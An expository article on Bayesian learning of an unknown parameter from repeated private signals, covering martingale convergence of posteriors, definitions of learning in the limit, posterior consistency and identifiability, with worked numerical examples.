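# Learning an unknown parameter from repeated private signals: when one observer's beliefs converge to the truth

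## A parameter, a stream of private signals, and Bayes' rule

In Bayesian learning, an observer who is unsure of some fixed quantity revises the probabilities of its possible values as evidence comes in. The quantity might be the bias of a coin, the effectiveness of a drug or the strength of demand for a product. Each observation is partly random, so no single one settles the matter, but the observer can keep collecting them. The observer usually ends up nearly certain of the truth, provided that they did not rule it out at the start, have the right model of how the observations arise, and receive observations whose frequencies differ from one possible value to another. These conditions are stricter than they seem, and convergence to the truth is harder to guarantee when there are infinitely many possible values.

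### The model

The unknown parameter, θ, has a set of possible values, Θ. Before the first signal, a chance mechanism that economists call nature selects one value from Θ, which never changes. The prior, p(θ), gives the probability that nature selects each value. In each period t = 0, 1, 2, and so on, the observer sees one signal, x_t, whose probabilities depend on θ. The observer's private history at the start of period t is the list of the t signals seen so far, h_t = (x_0, ..., x_{t−1}). The observer knows the prior and the probability of each signal under each value of θ, but does not know which value nature selected. Cripps (2024), in *Common Identification and Common Learning*, sets out this model for several people at once, with finitely many parameter values and signals. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, allows infinite sets of both.

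In the basic version, the signals are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) given θ. Every period's signal comes from the same distribution, and anyone who knew θ would learn nothing about later signals from earlier ones. This assumption holds for repeated tosses of one coin but fails for repeated laboratory tests on one contaminated blood sample, where an error in the first test makes the same error likely in the second.

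In a simple example, the parameter θ is either A or B, each with prior probability 1/2. Every period the observer sees a signal, either a or b. Signal a has probability 0.7 if θ is A and 0.3 if θ is B.

### Two probability measures

Theorems about learning refer to two different probability measures, and a reader who mixes them up will misread the theorems. The first, P^θ, gives the probabilities of signal sequences when the parameter has one particular value. Someone who already knew θ would use it. The second, P, is the observer's own overall measure before any signal arrives. It covers the parameter and the signals together, and for any event E that concerns the signals it is the average of the conditional measures, weighted by the prior:

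P(E) = Σ p(θ) P^θ(E), summing over the values of θ.

In the example, the first signal is a with probability 0.7 under P^A, 0.3 under P^B and 0.5 under P. The first two signals are both a with probability 0.49 under P^A and 0.09 under P^B, so 0.29 under P. The signals are therefore dependent under P, since independence would make this last probability 0.25. After seeing one a, the observer assigns probability 0.29/0.5 = 0.58 to a second. The observer can use past signals to predict future ones only because the signals, though independent given θ, are dependent when θ is unknown.

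The choice of measure matters most in the phrase "almost surely", which means with probability one. If beliefs converge to the truth almost surely under P, they may still fail to do so at some values of θ, provided the prior gives those values total probability zero. Almost sure convergence under P^θ for every θ allows no such exceptions. The two statements are equivalent when θ has finitely many possible values, each with positive prior probability.

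A prior over a parameter, such as a drug's effectiveness, need not mean that nature drew its value at random. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) instead treats the prior as a person's own degrees of belief, and a theorem of the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti makes it possible to do without the random draw. Suppose that, for an infinite sequence of signals with two possible outcomes, a person's probability for any finite pattern depends only on how many of each outcome it contains, not on their order. Then that person's probabilities are exactly those of someone who has a prior over an unknown success rate and regards the signals as independent given that rate. The calculations are the same whether the prior describes a random draw or a person's beliefs, but the value of a convergence theorem may differ between the two interpretations.

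### Bayes' rule in odds form

The posterior is the observer's probability for a value of θ after seeing a history. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(θ | h_t) = p(θ) P^θ(h_t) / Σ p(θ′) P^θ′(h_t),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the possible values θ′. The denominator is a nuisance to compute, but it is the same for every value of θ. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes it:

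P(A | h_t) / P(B | h_t) = (p(A) / p(B)) × (P^A(h_t) / P^B(h_t)).

The posterior odds on A against B equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the history under A divided by its probability under B. When signals are i.i.d. given θ, the likelihood ratio of a history is the product of the likelihood ratios of its individual signals, so the observer can update after each signal or once at the end and reach the same posterior.

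Liang illustrates the rule with a medical condition that one person in a hundred has, and a test that comes out positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19, but the prior odds are only 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 19 to 99, a probability of about 0.16. If the patient repeats the test and its errors are independent from one test to the next, the prior is not applied again, and each further positive result multiplies the current odds by 19. A second positive result brings the odds to 361 to 99 and the probability to 0.78, and a third brings the probability to almost 0.99.

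Savage points out two extreme cases of the rule. If the prior probability of a value is zero, no history can raise it, because zero times any finite likelihood ratio is zero. If a signal is impossible under some value, observing that signal once rules out the value permanently. Neither case arises in the 0.7 example, because each value starts with positive probability and no signal is conclusive.

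### Seven matches in ten, and seventy in a hundred

In the example, each a signal multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and each b signal multiplies them by 3/7. Suppose that θ is A and that seven of the first ten signals are a. The history has probability 0.7^7 × 0.3^3 under A and 0.3^7 × 0.7^3 under B. The ratio is (7/3)^7 × (3/7)^3 = (7/3)^4, or about 29.6. Since the prior odds are even, the posterior odds are about 30 to 1, and the posterior probability of A is 29.6/30.6, or about 0.97.

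With 70 matches in 100 signals, the proportion is the same but the odds are (7/3)^40, roughly 500 trillion to 1.

Every b exactly cancels one a, so only the difference between the two counts matters. In Liang's formula, which holds for any accuracy q above one half, the posterior after t signals, n of which are a, depends on the data only through 2n − t, the number of a's minus the number of b's. Four a's in four signals, seven in ten, 52 in 100 and 502 in 1,000 therefore all leave the observer with the same posterior, 0.97. The last of these histories is extremely improbable under either value, since 50.2% is almost equally far from the 70% expected under A and the 30% expected under B. This doesn't change the posterior, because the observer is sure that θ is one or the other and Bayes' rule compares the two values only with each other.

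The table shows how the posterior on A rises with the lead of a over b, for the observer in the example and for a sceptic whose prior on A is 0.01.

| Lead of a over b | Likelihood ratio | Posterior on A, prior 0.5 | Posterior on A, prior 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 161 | 0.994 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 4,784 | 0.9998 | 0.98 |
| 40 | about 5 × 10^14 | above 0.999999 | above 0.999999 |

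If both people see the same signals, their odds differ by a factor of 99 however many there are. Their probabilities still converge, because odds of a trillion to one and 99 trillion to one both correspond to probabilities very close to 1.

The a's and b's cancel only if the signal is equally accurate under both values. Suppose it matches with probability 0.7 when θ is A but only 0.6 when θ is B. An a now multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and a b halves them, so a b outweighs an a. Four a's in four signals favour A by about 9 to 1, while 52 a's in 100 favour B by about 65 to 1, although the lead is four in both cases. The order of i.i.d. signals is still irrelevant, so the observer needs to keep only the two counts.

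Ten signals can also mislead. When θ is A, the chance of four or fewer a's in ten is a little under 5%, in which case the observer leans towards B. The chance of a five-five split, which leaves the posterior at 1/2, is 10%, and the chance of seven or more a's is 65%. As the signals accumulate, the share of a's settles near 0.7 by the law of large numbers, their lead over b's grows without limit, and the posterior on A tends to one.

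All those percentages are probabilities under P^A, but the observer can only use P. After one signal, the posterior on A will be either 0.7 or 0.3. Under P these are equally likely, so the expected posterior is 0.5, the same as the prior. Liang shows that the expected posterior under P equals the prior for any signal, since an observer who expected to become more confident of A should be more confident already. Under P^A, however, the expected posterior is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Someone who knows the truth can therefore predict which way the observer's beliefs will tend to move, but the observer can't.

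Odds also help determine when to act. Suppose an action gains 1 if θ is A and loses c if θ is B, while waiting gains and loses nothing. Acting is worthwhile once the odds on A reach c to 1. A lead of four justifies the action for any loss up to 29, and a loss of 1,000 requires a lead of nine. In *Common Learning*, Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2006) use payoffs of this kind for two people who must act together. They observe that standard learning results already guarantee that one person acting alone will eventually reach the required confidence.

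### What "private" adds

The observer updates beliefs in the same way when other people also receive private signals. Cripps describes nature as drawing a profile of signals each period, one for each person, from a joint distribution that depends on θ. A person who sees only their own signal needs only the distribution of that signal, called its marginal distribution, to compute a posterior on θ. Its correlation with other people's signals doesn't affect that posterior.

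How one person's signals are related to other people's greatly affects what she can infer about their beliefs. Let Ann and Bob each receive ten signals of accuracy 0.7, and let Ann see seven a's. Her posterior on A is 0.97 however their signals are related. If the two always receive identical signals, and she knows this, she is certain that Bob's posterior is 0.97 too. If their signals are independent given θ, she assigns a probability of only about 0.63 to Bob having seen seven or more a's and so being at least as confident in A as she is. Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2011), in *Common Learning with Intertemporal Dependence*, note that in general an agent knows whether their own belief in a value has passed a given level, but need not know whether the other agent's has.

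If signals are public and everyone has the same prior, and everyone knows this, then everyone can work out everyone else's posterior. The 2006 version of *Common Learning* gives the example of rival firms doing research on the same question. If each firm sees the results of all the experiments, their beliefs are common knowledge. But if a firm sees only its own results and whether its rival is still doing research, beliefs become private. Whether beliefs are private doesn't matter for a single observer who has no need to coordinate with anyone.

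### Where the question arose

The American mathematician Joseph Doob presented the first general theorem at a colloquium in Lyon in the summer of 1948, and his lecture was published the following year. His main subject was martingales, random sequences whose expected next value, given the past, is their present value. According to Locker (2009), in *Doob at Lyon*, the last part of the lecture applied them to "inverse probabilities", the old name for reasoning from observations back to what produced them. Doob put a prior on the parameter, assumed that different values give different distributions of observations, and proved that the observer's expectation of the parameter converges almost surely to its actual value. Only the statistician C. R. Rao asked questions afterwards, and he wanted to know whether the method could work without a prior. The theorem's guarantee does depend on the prior.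 Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, explains that it covers a set of parameter values with prior probability 1, but not the values outside that set.

Savage took up the question in a book on the foundations of statistics, first published in 1954. If probability is personal opinion, we need to explain why people with different opinions should come to agree. Savage proved that, with finitely many parameter values and i.i.d. signals, a person "is almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth" and knows this in advance. Philosophers now describe this as evidence "washing out" the prior. The two right-hand columns of the table above show a small example.

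Economists later used the result as an assumption. In *Common Learning*, Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2008) study whether the true value becomes approximate common knowledge between two agents whose signals are independent over time but may be correlated with each other. Their 2006 draft begins by supposing that each agent would learn the parameter on their own, meaning that for every θ, the agent's posterior on θ tends to one almost surely under P^θ.

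## What it means to learn the parameter in the limit

Cripps and colleagues' assumption is about whole infinite sequences of signals. A second definition of learning looks at one date at a time. An observer learns the value θ if, for every q below 1,

P^θ( P(θ | h_t) ≥ q ) → 1 as t → ∞.

The inner probability is the observer's posterior on θ after a given history. The outer probability is the chance, when θ is the true value, that this posterior is at least q. The observer individually learns if the condition holds for every θ in Θ. An observer who is always certain of A, whatever the signals, learns A in this sense but not B, and so does not individually learn.

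Liang also gives a version that uses the same number q for the confidence level and the probability. For each q, there is a date after which the posterior exceeds q with probability above q. This is the same condition, because applying it with a larger q gives a higher probability that the posterior exceeds the original level.

In the running example, where each signal matches the parameter with probability 0.7 and the prior is even, the observer learns θ in the limit whichever of the two values it takes. The table shows the probability that the observer has reached a given confidence in A when θ is A.

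| Signals seen | Posterior on A at least 0.95 | Posterior on A at least 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.994 | 0.95 |
| 100 | above 0.9999 | 0.9995 |

For random quantities in general, almost-sure convergence is stronger than convergence in probability. For example, suppose a number equals 1/2 in period t with probability 1/t, independently of other periods, and equals 1 otherwise. The probability that it equals 1 in period t tends to one, so it converges to 1 in probability. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma the number almost surely equals 1/2 infinitely often and never converges. *On Learning with Finite Memory* (2012) distinguishes the same two kinds of convergence for people's decisions, and its results for them differ. For the posterior of an observer who remembers every signal, the two kinds coincide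 because posteriors are martingales.

### Why posteriors always converge

Before the first signal, the observer's expected posterior equals the prior, and the same holds at every later date. Write π_t for the posterior P(θ | h_t) on a fixed value θ. Then

E[π_{t+1} | h_t] = Σ P(x | h_t) P(θ | h_t, x) = Σ P(θ and x | h_t) = π_t,

summing over the possible signals x. This makes the sequence of posteriors a martingale under P, and since each one lies between 0 and 1, a bounded one. For instance, after one a the observer's posterior on A is 0.7. A second a, to which the observer gives probability 0.58, would raise it to about 0.845, and a b would return it to 0.5. The average is 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.7.

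By Doob's martingale convergence theorem, a bounded martingale converges almost surely. In the proof, a gambler trades a claim whose price is the posterior π_t. The gambler buys when the price is below 0.4, sells once it is above 0.6, and repeats. Each completed round gains at least 0.2, and an unfinished last round loses at most 0.4. Since the price is a martingale, no such trading rule has a positive expected profit. The expected number of completed rounds is therefore at most 0.4/0.2 = 2, however long the gambler plays. The same argument works for any other pair of levels, so the posterior almost surely does not oscillate forever between any two levels, and therefore converges.

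The limit, π_∞, is the probability of θ given everything the observer will ever see. *Herding with Multiple States* (2026), which studies people who watch one another's choices, applies the argument to arbitrary spaces of parameter values. The belief in any measurable set of values is a bounded martingale, so it also converges.

All this holds almost surely under P, the observer's own measure. To carry it over to P^θ, recall that P is the average of the conditional measures, weighted by the prior. For any event E, then, P(E) ≥ p(θ) P^θ(E), and if p(θ) is positive,

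P^θ(E) ≤ P(E) / p(θ).

Any event that has probability zero under P, such as the posterior failing to converge, also has probability zero under P^θ.

Under P^θ the posterior on θ tends to rise, so it is no longer a martingale. Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, describe it as a submartingale, a sequence whose expected next value is at least its present value. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next signal under θ is its probability under P multiplied by π_{t+1}/π_t. The expected next posterior under P^θ is therefore E[π_{t+1}² | h_t]/π_t, where E is taken under P. The mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean, so this is at least π_t²/π_t = π_t. After one signal a, someone who knows that θ is A expects the observer's posterior to rise from 0.7 to about 0.74.

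### The two definitions agree

Suppose p(θ) is positive and the posterior on θ tends to 1 almost surely under P^θ. Then for any q below 1, there is almost surely a date after which the posterior stays above q. The probability that this date has passed by period t tends to 1 as t grows, so the observer learns θ in the date-by-date sense.

The converse needs the martingale property, which ensures that the posterior has a limit π_∞ with P^θ-probability one. Suppose the observer learns θ in the date-by-date sense. If the limit were below 1 with positive P^θ-probability, there would be some q below 1 and some δ above 0 such that π_∞ < q with P^θ-probability δ. On every sequence of signals where the limit is below q, the posterior is below q from some date on. The P^θ-probability of a posterior below q would therefore stay near δ or above it at all late dates. But by assumption this probability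 tends to zero, so the limit is 1 with P^θ-probability one.

The proof requires an observer who remembers the whole history and updates by Bayes' rule with the correct probabilities. The signals don't have to be i.i.d. or come from a finite set.

In their 2006 draft of *Common Learning*, Cripps and colleagues write that the almost-sure version "implies (but is not equivalent to)" the date-by-date one. That is true of random variables in general, but the two versions are equivalent for posteriors in the draft's model, which has finitely many parameter values. The proof of equivalence needs only that posteriors are a bounded martingale, which the draft notes just before the remark. The draft even relies on the equivalence a few lines later. It defines common learning date by date, as approximate common knowledge of the parameter with a probability that tends to one, and infers that each agent's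 posterior on the truth converges to 1 almost surely. The draft's main results don't depend on the remark.

### Convergence without learning

Posteriors converge even when the signals are uninformative. Suppose signal a has probability 0.7 whether θ is A or B. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so an observer with a prior of 0.5 stays at 0.5 forever and learns nothing about θ. An observer with a prior of 0.01 also stays there, so the two never agree.

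Learning can also be partial. Cripps gives an example with four parameter values in which one agent sees a 0 half the time under the first and second values, two thirds of the time under the third and three fifths of the time under the fourth. If the first value is true, the agent eventually rules out the third and fourth, but the signals never change the relative odds of the first two. With equal priors, the agent's beliefs converge to one half on each of those two values.

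If the signals in the running example instead stop after the tenth, the limit is the posterior at that point, which is 0.97 if seven of the ten were a's and 0.5 if five were. The limit depends on chance and may favour the wrong value. The observer has still used the evidence correctly. When the posterior ends at 0.97, θ is A with probability 0.97 under P.

An observer who has the right model and gives the true value a positive prior almost surely does not become certain in the limit that this value is false. *The Bounded Bayesian* (2013) contains the main step of the proof. When θ is true, the likelihood ratio of any other value to θ is a non-negative martingale under P^θ, so it converges to a finite number. The same is true of the prior-weighted average of these ratios, so the odds against the truth cannot grow without limit. The posterior on the true value may converge to any positive probability,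 but it converges to 1 only if the signals distinguish that value from all the others.

### A continuum of possible values

Let θ now be the probability that a coin lands heads, with a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1. Each value of θ has prior probability zero, so it also has posterior probability zero after any number of tosses. By the definition above, an observer could therefore never learn the coin's bias.

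The solution is to consider neighbourhoods of the true value. After seven heads in ten tosses, the posterior probability that the bias lies within 0.05 of 0.7 is about 0.29. After 70 heads in 100 it is about 0.73, and after 700 in 1,000 it is above 0.999. Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, call the posterior consistent at a value θ₀ if the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ₀ tends to 1, almost surely under P^θ₀. To explain the idea, they imagine an oracle who knows the true value and can confirm that the observer would get close to it with enough observations.

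Equivalently, the posterior converges weakly to a point mass at θ₀, a distribution that puts all its probability there. This means that for every bounded continuous function of the parameter, the posterior expectation tends to the function's value at θ₀. Weak convergence is the right notion because stricter ones would fail in this example, where the posterior gives θ₀ itself probability 0 at every date while the point mass gives it probability 1.

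If Θ is finite, each value has a neighbourhood that contains no other value, so posterior consistency reduces to the earlier definition. *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems* (2019) shows that the posterior also settles on the true value when Θ is countably infinite, provided the parameter is discrete and the posterior is consistent at every value. This is less obvious, because a neighbourhood of the true value may always contain others. Suppose the possible biases are 1/2, 1/2 + 1/3, 1/2 + 1/4, 1/2 + 1/5 and so on, each with positive prior probability. Every neighbourhood of 1/2 contains infinitely many of the other values, so concentrating near 1/2 does not by itself mean settling on 1/2. But when the posterior is consistent at every value, the infinite sequence of signals reveals θ. The probability of 1/2 given the whole sequence is therefore 1 if θ = 1/2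 and 0 otherwise, and the posterior on 1/2 converges to that probability.

Economists often care about the posterior mean because many decisions depend only on it. Convergence of the posterior mean to the true value neither implies posterior consistency nor follows from it. Suppose that θ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal prior probabilities, the true value is 0, and the signals are pure noise. The posterior mean equals the true value at every date, although the observer learns nothing. Conversely, suppose that the posterior at date t puts probability 1 − 1/t on the true value, 0, and probability 1/t on the value t². The probability of every neighbourhood of 0 tends to 1, but the mean is t, which grows without limit. When Θ is bounded, consistency does imply convergence of the mean, because the effect of a bounded error on the mean tends to zero as its probability does.

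For this reason, authors who need a stronger result than consistency prove it separately. Miller has one theorem for posterior expectations and another for neighbourhoods. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) derives weak convergence from the neighbourhood theorem. To show that the posterior variance also vanishes, it applies the theorem on expectations to a function of the parameter and to that function's square. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) makes a similar distinction for a learner with a wrong model. Its argument that behaviour converges requires more than the posterior concentrating in every neighbourhood of a limit, so it proves a stronger kind of convergence.

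### Almost every value, or every value

Beliefs can converge to the truth with probability one under P and still fail to converge at some true values, as long as the set of those values has prior probability zero, because such a set adds nothing to the average that defines P. Doob's theorem therefore gives convergence only for "almost every value under the prior", meaning all values outside such a set. With a smooth prior on a continuum, each individual value has probability zero and might be an exception, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for a particular coin.

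The exceptions may also be numerous by standards other than the observer's prior. Suppose that an observer's prior for the coin's bias is uniform on the interval from 0 to 0.5. If the bias is in fact 0.7, the observer's beliefs cannot converge to it, because the posterior always gives zero probability to values above 0.5. The posterior is therefore inconsistent at every bias above 0.5, which is half of all the possibilities, yet it is consistent at almost every value under the prior. Liang's example is more extreme. An observer who starts out certain that θ is 0 learns the truth for "almost every" value, because the prior gives all its probability to 0.

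The equivalence of the two definitions of learning weakens in the same way. The step from P to P^θ divided by p(θ), which is now zero, so convergence under P carries over to P^θ for almost every θ but may not hold at a given one. Anyone claiming posterior consistency at a particular value has to specify whether it holds almost surely or only date by date.

### Learning at finite dates

An observer who will learn the truth in the limit can still be badly wrong at any finite date. In the running example, when θ is A, there is a (3/7)⁴ probability, or about 3.4%, that the b's will at some point lead the a's by four. At that point the observer is 97% sure of B.

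Beliefs need not improve with each signal, even on average. Hart and Rinott show that, with only two possible values, someone who knows the truth expects each new signal to lower the observer's belief in the false one. With three or more, the expected belief in a false value can rise. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.1, with equal priors, and the truth is 0.6. After one toss, the posterior on 0.7 is 0.5 if the coin lands heads and 0.1875 if it lands tails. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.375, up from a prior of 0.333. This happens because the toss is mainly evidence against 0.1, which on average raises belief in both of the other values. Hart and Rinott find that the expected belief in a false value can rise and fall many times before converging to zero, even in simple coin tossing.

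The definitions also don't specify how fast the observer learns. If the signal's accuracy were 0.51 instead of 0.7, the observer would still individually learn, but a posterior of 0.95 would require a lead of 74. At an average gain of 0.02 per signal, that takes about 3,700 signals, compared with about ten at an accuracy of 0.7. In both cases the posterior stays below 1 at every finite date, because no signal is conclusive.

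Sometimes there is no date by which learning is certain to have begun. Cripps and colleagues (2011) describe a "noisy clock" that starts in a state where both agents see only uninformative signals. In each period the clock may leave that state, and informative signals soon follow once it does. Each agent almost surely learns the parameter. But if the chance of leaving is 10% per period, there is a 12% chance that the clock is still in its starting state after 20 periods, and that chance stays positive after any number of periods.

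Finally, the observer cannot check that learning has succeeded. The definition concerns the posterior on the true value, but the observer sees only that the posterior on A, say, has passed 0.95. When θ is B, this happens about 1% of the time after ten signals, and the observer cannot use the history to tell those cases from the ones in which θ is A. The observer may be sure in advance that the posterior on the truth will tend to 1, but at any given date has only the posterior itself to judge whether it is close.

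## Identifiability: which values the signals can tell apart

An observer can't learn θ from signals that have the same probabilities under every value of θ. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, call two parameter values observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution of observations, and call a model identifiable if no two of its values are observationally equivalent. Here the observation is the observer's whole private history, so θ and θ′ are observationally equivalent if P^θ(h_t) = P^θ′(h_t) for every history h_t of every length.

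If signals are i.i.d. given θ, comparing the distributions of a single signal is enough to determine whether two values of θ can be told apart, because the probabilities of one signal determine those of every history. If signals aren't i.i.d., two values can give each single signal the same distribution but give histories different distributions. Suppose θ is either A or B, and a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails on any given toss under both values. Under A the tosses are independent, while under B each toss after the first lands opposite to the one before. A single toss gives no information about θ, but ten tosses alternate perfectly with probability 1 under B and 1/512 under A.

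### Why learning requires identifiability

Let θ and θ′ be observationally equivalent, each with positive prior probability. The likelihood ratio of every possible history is then 1, and Bayes' rule in odds form gives

P(θ | h_t) / P(θ′ | h_t) = p(θ) / p(θ′).

The posterior odds therefore always equal the prior odds. Since the two posteriors add up to at most 1, the posterior on θ cannot exceed p(θ) / (p(θ) + p(θ′)), which is below 1. So the observer cannot learn θ when it is true, and the same argument applies to θ′. The proof holds whether or not the signals are i.i.d. and however many values Θ contains.

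With equal priors, neither posterior can exceed one half. Making the priors unequal raises the limit on one posterior and lowers the limit on the other. If p(θ) is 99 times p(θ′), the posterior on θ can reach 0.99, but the posterior on θ′ cannot exceed 0.01, even when θ′ is true.

Other methods of inference have the same limitation. Histories have the same probabilities under θ and θ′, so any rule that uses the history to guess the parameter will guess θ equally often whichever value is true. If the rule is right 90% of the time when θ is true, it is wrong at least 90% of the time when θ′ is true. For this reason, no one can consistently estimate an unidentified parameter, as Dufour and Hsiao note.

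Some features of an unidentifiable parameter may still be identifiable. Dufour and Hsiao define a function of θ as identifiable if it takes the same value at all observationally equivalent values of θ. In their example, the signal is normally distributed with mean μ₁ − μ₂. The difference is identifiable, but neither μ₁ nor μ₂ is, because infinitely many pairs (μ₁, μ₂) have the same difference.

### The identification partition

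Observational equivalence divides Θ into groups, or cells, of values that one observer's signals cannot tell apart. Cripps calls this grouping the observer's identification partition. The parameter is identifiable for that observer if every cell contains a single value.

The four-value example that illustrated partial learning has a second agent, whose signals divide the values differently. Each agent sees a 0 or a 1 every period, with these probabilities:

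| True value | Agent 1 sees 0 | Agent 2 sees 0 | Both see 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| θ₂ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| θ₃ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| θ₄ | 3/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |

Agent 1 cannot tell θ₁ from θ₂, so her partition is {θ₁, θ₂}, {θ₃}, {θ₄}. Agent 2 cannot tell θ₁ from θ₃, so his partition is {θ₁, θ₃}, {θ₂}, {θ₄}. Both agents learn θ₄ when it is true, although the parameter is not identifiable for either of them.

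Because the odds within a cell Q never change, every value θ in it satisfies

P(θ | h_t) = P(Q | h_t) × p(θ) / p(Q).

With finitely many values and i.i.d. signals, the posterior on the true cell Q tends to 1. The posterior on each value θ in Q therefore tends to p(θ) / p(Q), its prior probability conditional on Q.

Suppose both agents start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on θ₁ to θ₄. Their beliefs converge to the following limits:

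| True value | Agent 1's limit | Agent 2's limit |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.8 on θ₁, 0.2 on θ₂ | 0.57 on θ₁, 0.43 on θ₃ |
| θ₂ | 0.8 on θ₁, 0.2 on θ₂ | 1 on θ₂ |
| θ₃ | 1 on θ₃ | 0.57 on θ₁, 0.43 on θ₃ |
| θ₄ | 1 on θ₄ | 1 on θ₄ |

When θ₂ is true, agent 1 ends up 80% sure of θ₁, and more signals will not change this. Her beliefs are still well calibrated under her own measure P, since θ₁ is true in 80% of the cases in which she reaches this limit. But an observer who saw the same signals but started with 0.1 on θ₁ and 0.4 on θ₂ would end up 80% sure of θ₂. Both would learn that the true value is in the cell {θ₁, θ₂}, but they would always disagree about which of the two is more likely.

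The agents could find the true value by pooling what they learn. If θ₁ is true, agent 1 eventually rules out θ₃ and θ₄, and agent 2 eventually rules out θ₂ and θ₄, which leaves only θ₁. The same works for the other three values, because a cell of agent 1's partition and a cell of agent 2's never share more than one value. If the agents do not pool what they learn, they learn less in common than either learns alone.

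### Private signals and pooled signals

An agent's identification partition depends only on the marginal distribution of that agent's own signals, even though all the information about θ may lie in how two agents' signals are related.

Suppose that Ann and Bob each toss a coin every period and see only their own. Under one value of θ the two coins always match, and under the other they always differ. Each coin is fair under both values. Ann therefore sees any particular sequence of t tosses with probability 1/2^t whatever θ is, so her beliefs stay at her prior, and Bob's stay at his. But if they compared their coins in a single period, they would know θ for certain.

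The relation between the coins need not be perfect. If they match with probability 0.7 under the first value and 0.3 under the second, each pair of tosses is a signal of accuracy 0.7, as in the running example. Ann and Bob still learn nothing separately, but someone who starts from even odds, sees both coins and counts seven matches in ten tosses assigns probability 0.97 to the first value.

Telling each other their beliefs wouldn't help Ann and Bob, because their posteriors equal their priors whatever they see. They have to compare their actual tosses. Sharing beliefs would help in Cripps's example, where each agent's beliefs eventually show which cell contains the truth. Whether a parameter is identifiable depends on what a particular observer sees, and one extra observation can make the difference. In the case of perfect matching, Ann needs to see only one of Bob's tosses.

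### How beliefs about unidentified quantities change

A proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1, always gives a posterior, whether or not the parameter is identifiable. The statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior, but warns that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior.

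The identified quantities may not be the ones of interest. Beliefs about an unidentified quantity can still change a good deal if the prior links it to an identified one. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, use the statistician Philip Dawid's definition, under which one part of a parameter is unidentified if the data provide no further information about it once the other part is known. They point out that the data can still change beliefs about the unidentified part when the other part is unknown.

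A firm's accounts can illustrate Dufour and Hsiao's normal example. Each month, an observer sees the firm's profit, which is average revenue μ₁ minus average cost μ₂, plus noise. Both averages are measured as deviations from a forecast, and the observer's priors on them are independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Over many months, average profit settles at 2 above forecast. The observer never sees revenue, but their belief about μ₁ converges to a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/2, which raises the probability that average revenue is above forecast from 0.5 to 0.92.

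The signals do not change beliefs about the sum μ₁ + μ₂, because the sum is independent of the difference under this prior. In Poirier's terms, the data are uninformative about the sum.

The limit depends on the prior. If the observer had been less sure of revenue than of cost, with a prior variance of 4 for revenue and 1 for cost, the same profits would have led to a mean of 1.6 for revenue instead of 1. Two observers with these two priors will come to agree about profit but will still disagree about revenue, however long they watch the firm.

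San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, derive the general rule. Let φ be the identified part of the parameter and γ the quantity of interest. Then

P(γ | h_t) = Σ P(γ | φ) P(φ | h_t), summing over the values of φ.

The signals affect only the second factor. The first, P(γ | φ), comes from the prior and stays fixed. So as the posterior on φ concentrates on the true value φ₀, the posterior on γ tends to P(γ | φ₀). If φ varies continuously, this also requires P(γ | φ) to change smoothly with φ.

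San Martín and González conclude that the observer is really learning only about φ, not γ. They illustrate this with three values, a₁, a₂ and a₃, of which a₂ and a₃ are observationally equivalent. One signal has probability 1/2 under a₁ and 1/3 under both a₂ and a₃. If the priors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, seeing this signal lowers the probability of a₂ from 0.4 to 0.32 and that of a₃ from 0.1 to 0.08, but a₂ is still four times as probable as a₃. They recommend merging a₂ and a₃ into one value, since calculating separate posteriors for them is "not worth" the trouble.

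When this kind of change occurs, Florens and Simoni (2021) say in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that the data are informative about the unidentified parameter. They add that a parameter finer than the data can identify may be worth keeping, because a person's prior information may be about it or a decision may depend on it.

The two papers agree on the mathematics and differ mainly over what counts as "learning". The change in beliefs is useful to an observer whose decision depends on the firm's revenue, because under that observer's prior the expected squared error of the best revenue estimate falls from 1 to 1/2. But it can fall no further, and the observer can't find out from any number of profits whether the prior was right about how revenue and cost are related. San Martín and González are right that anyone who reports such a posterior should warn readers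 of this.

#### Can a prior make a parameter identifiable?

A strong prior cannot make an unidentified parameter identifiable unless it rules values out altogether. In another of San Martín and González's examples, the signals are normal with mean |a| and variance 1, so they reveal the size of a but not its sign. Suppose the prior density at 2 is 999 times that at −2. The observer then ends up 99.9% sure that a is 2, whether it is actually 2 or −2.

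If the prior gives negative numbers probability zero, a is identified in the Bayesian sense. Florens and Simoni state more generally that, under mild technical assumptions, a Bayesian model is identified if all values outside some set with prior probability zero give different distributions of the data. Like convergence for "almost every value under the prior", this kind of identifiability allows exceptions that have prior probability zero. For example, if a is −2 but the observer has ruled out negative numbers, the observer will grow ever more confident that a is close to 2.

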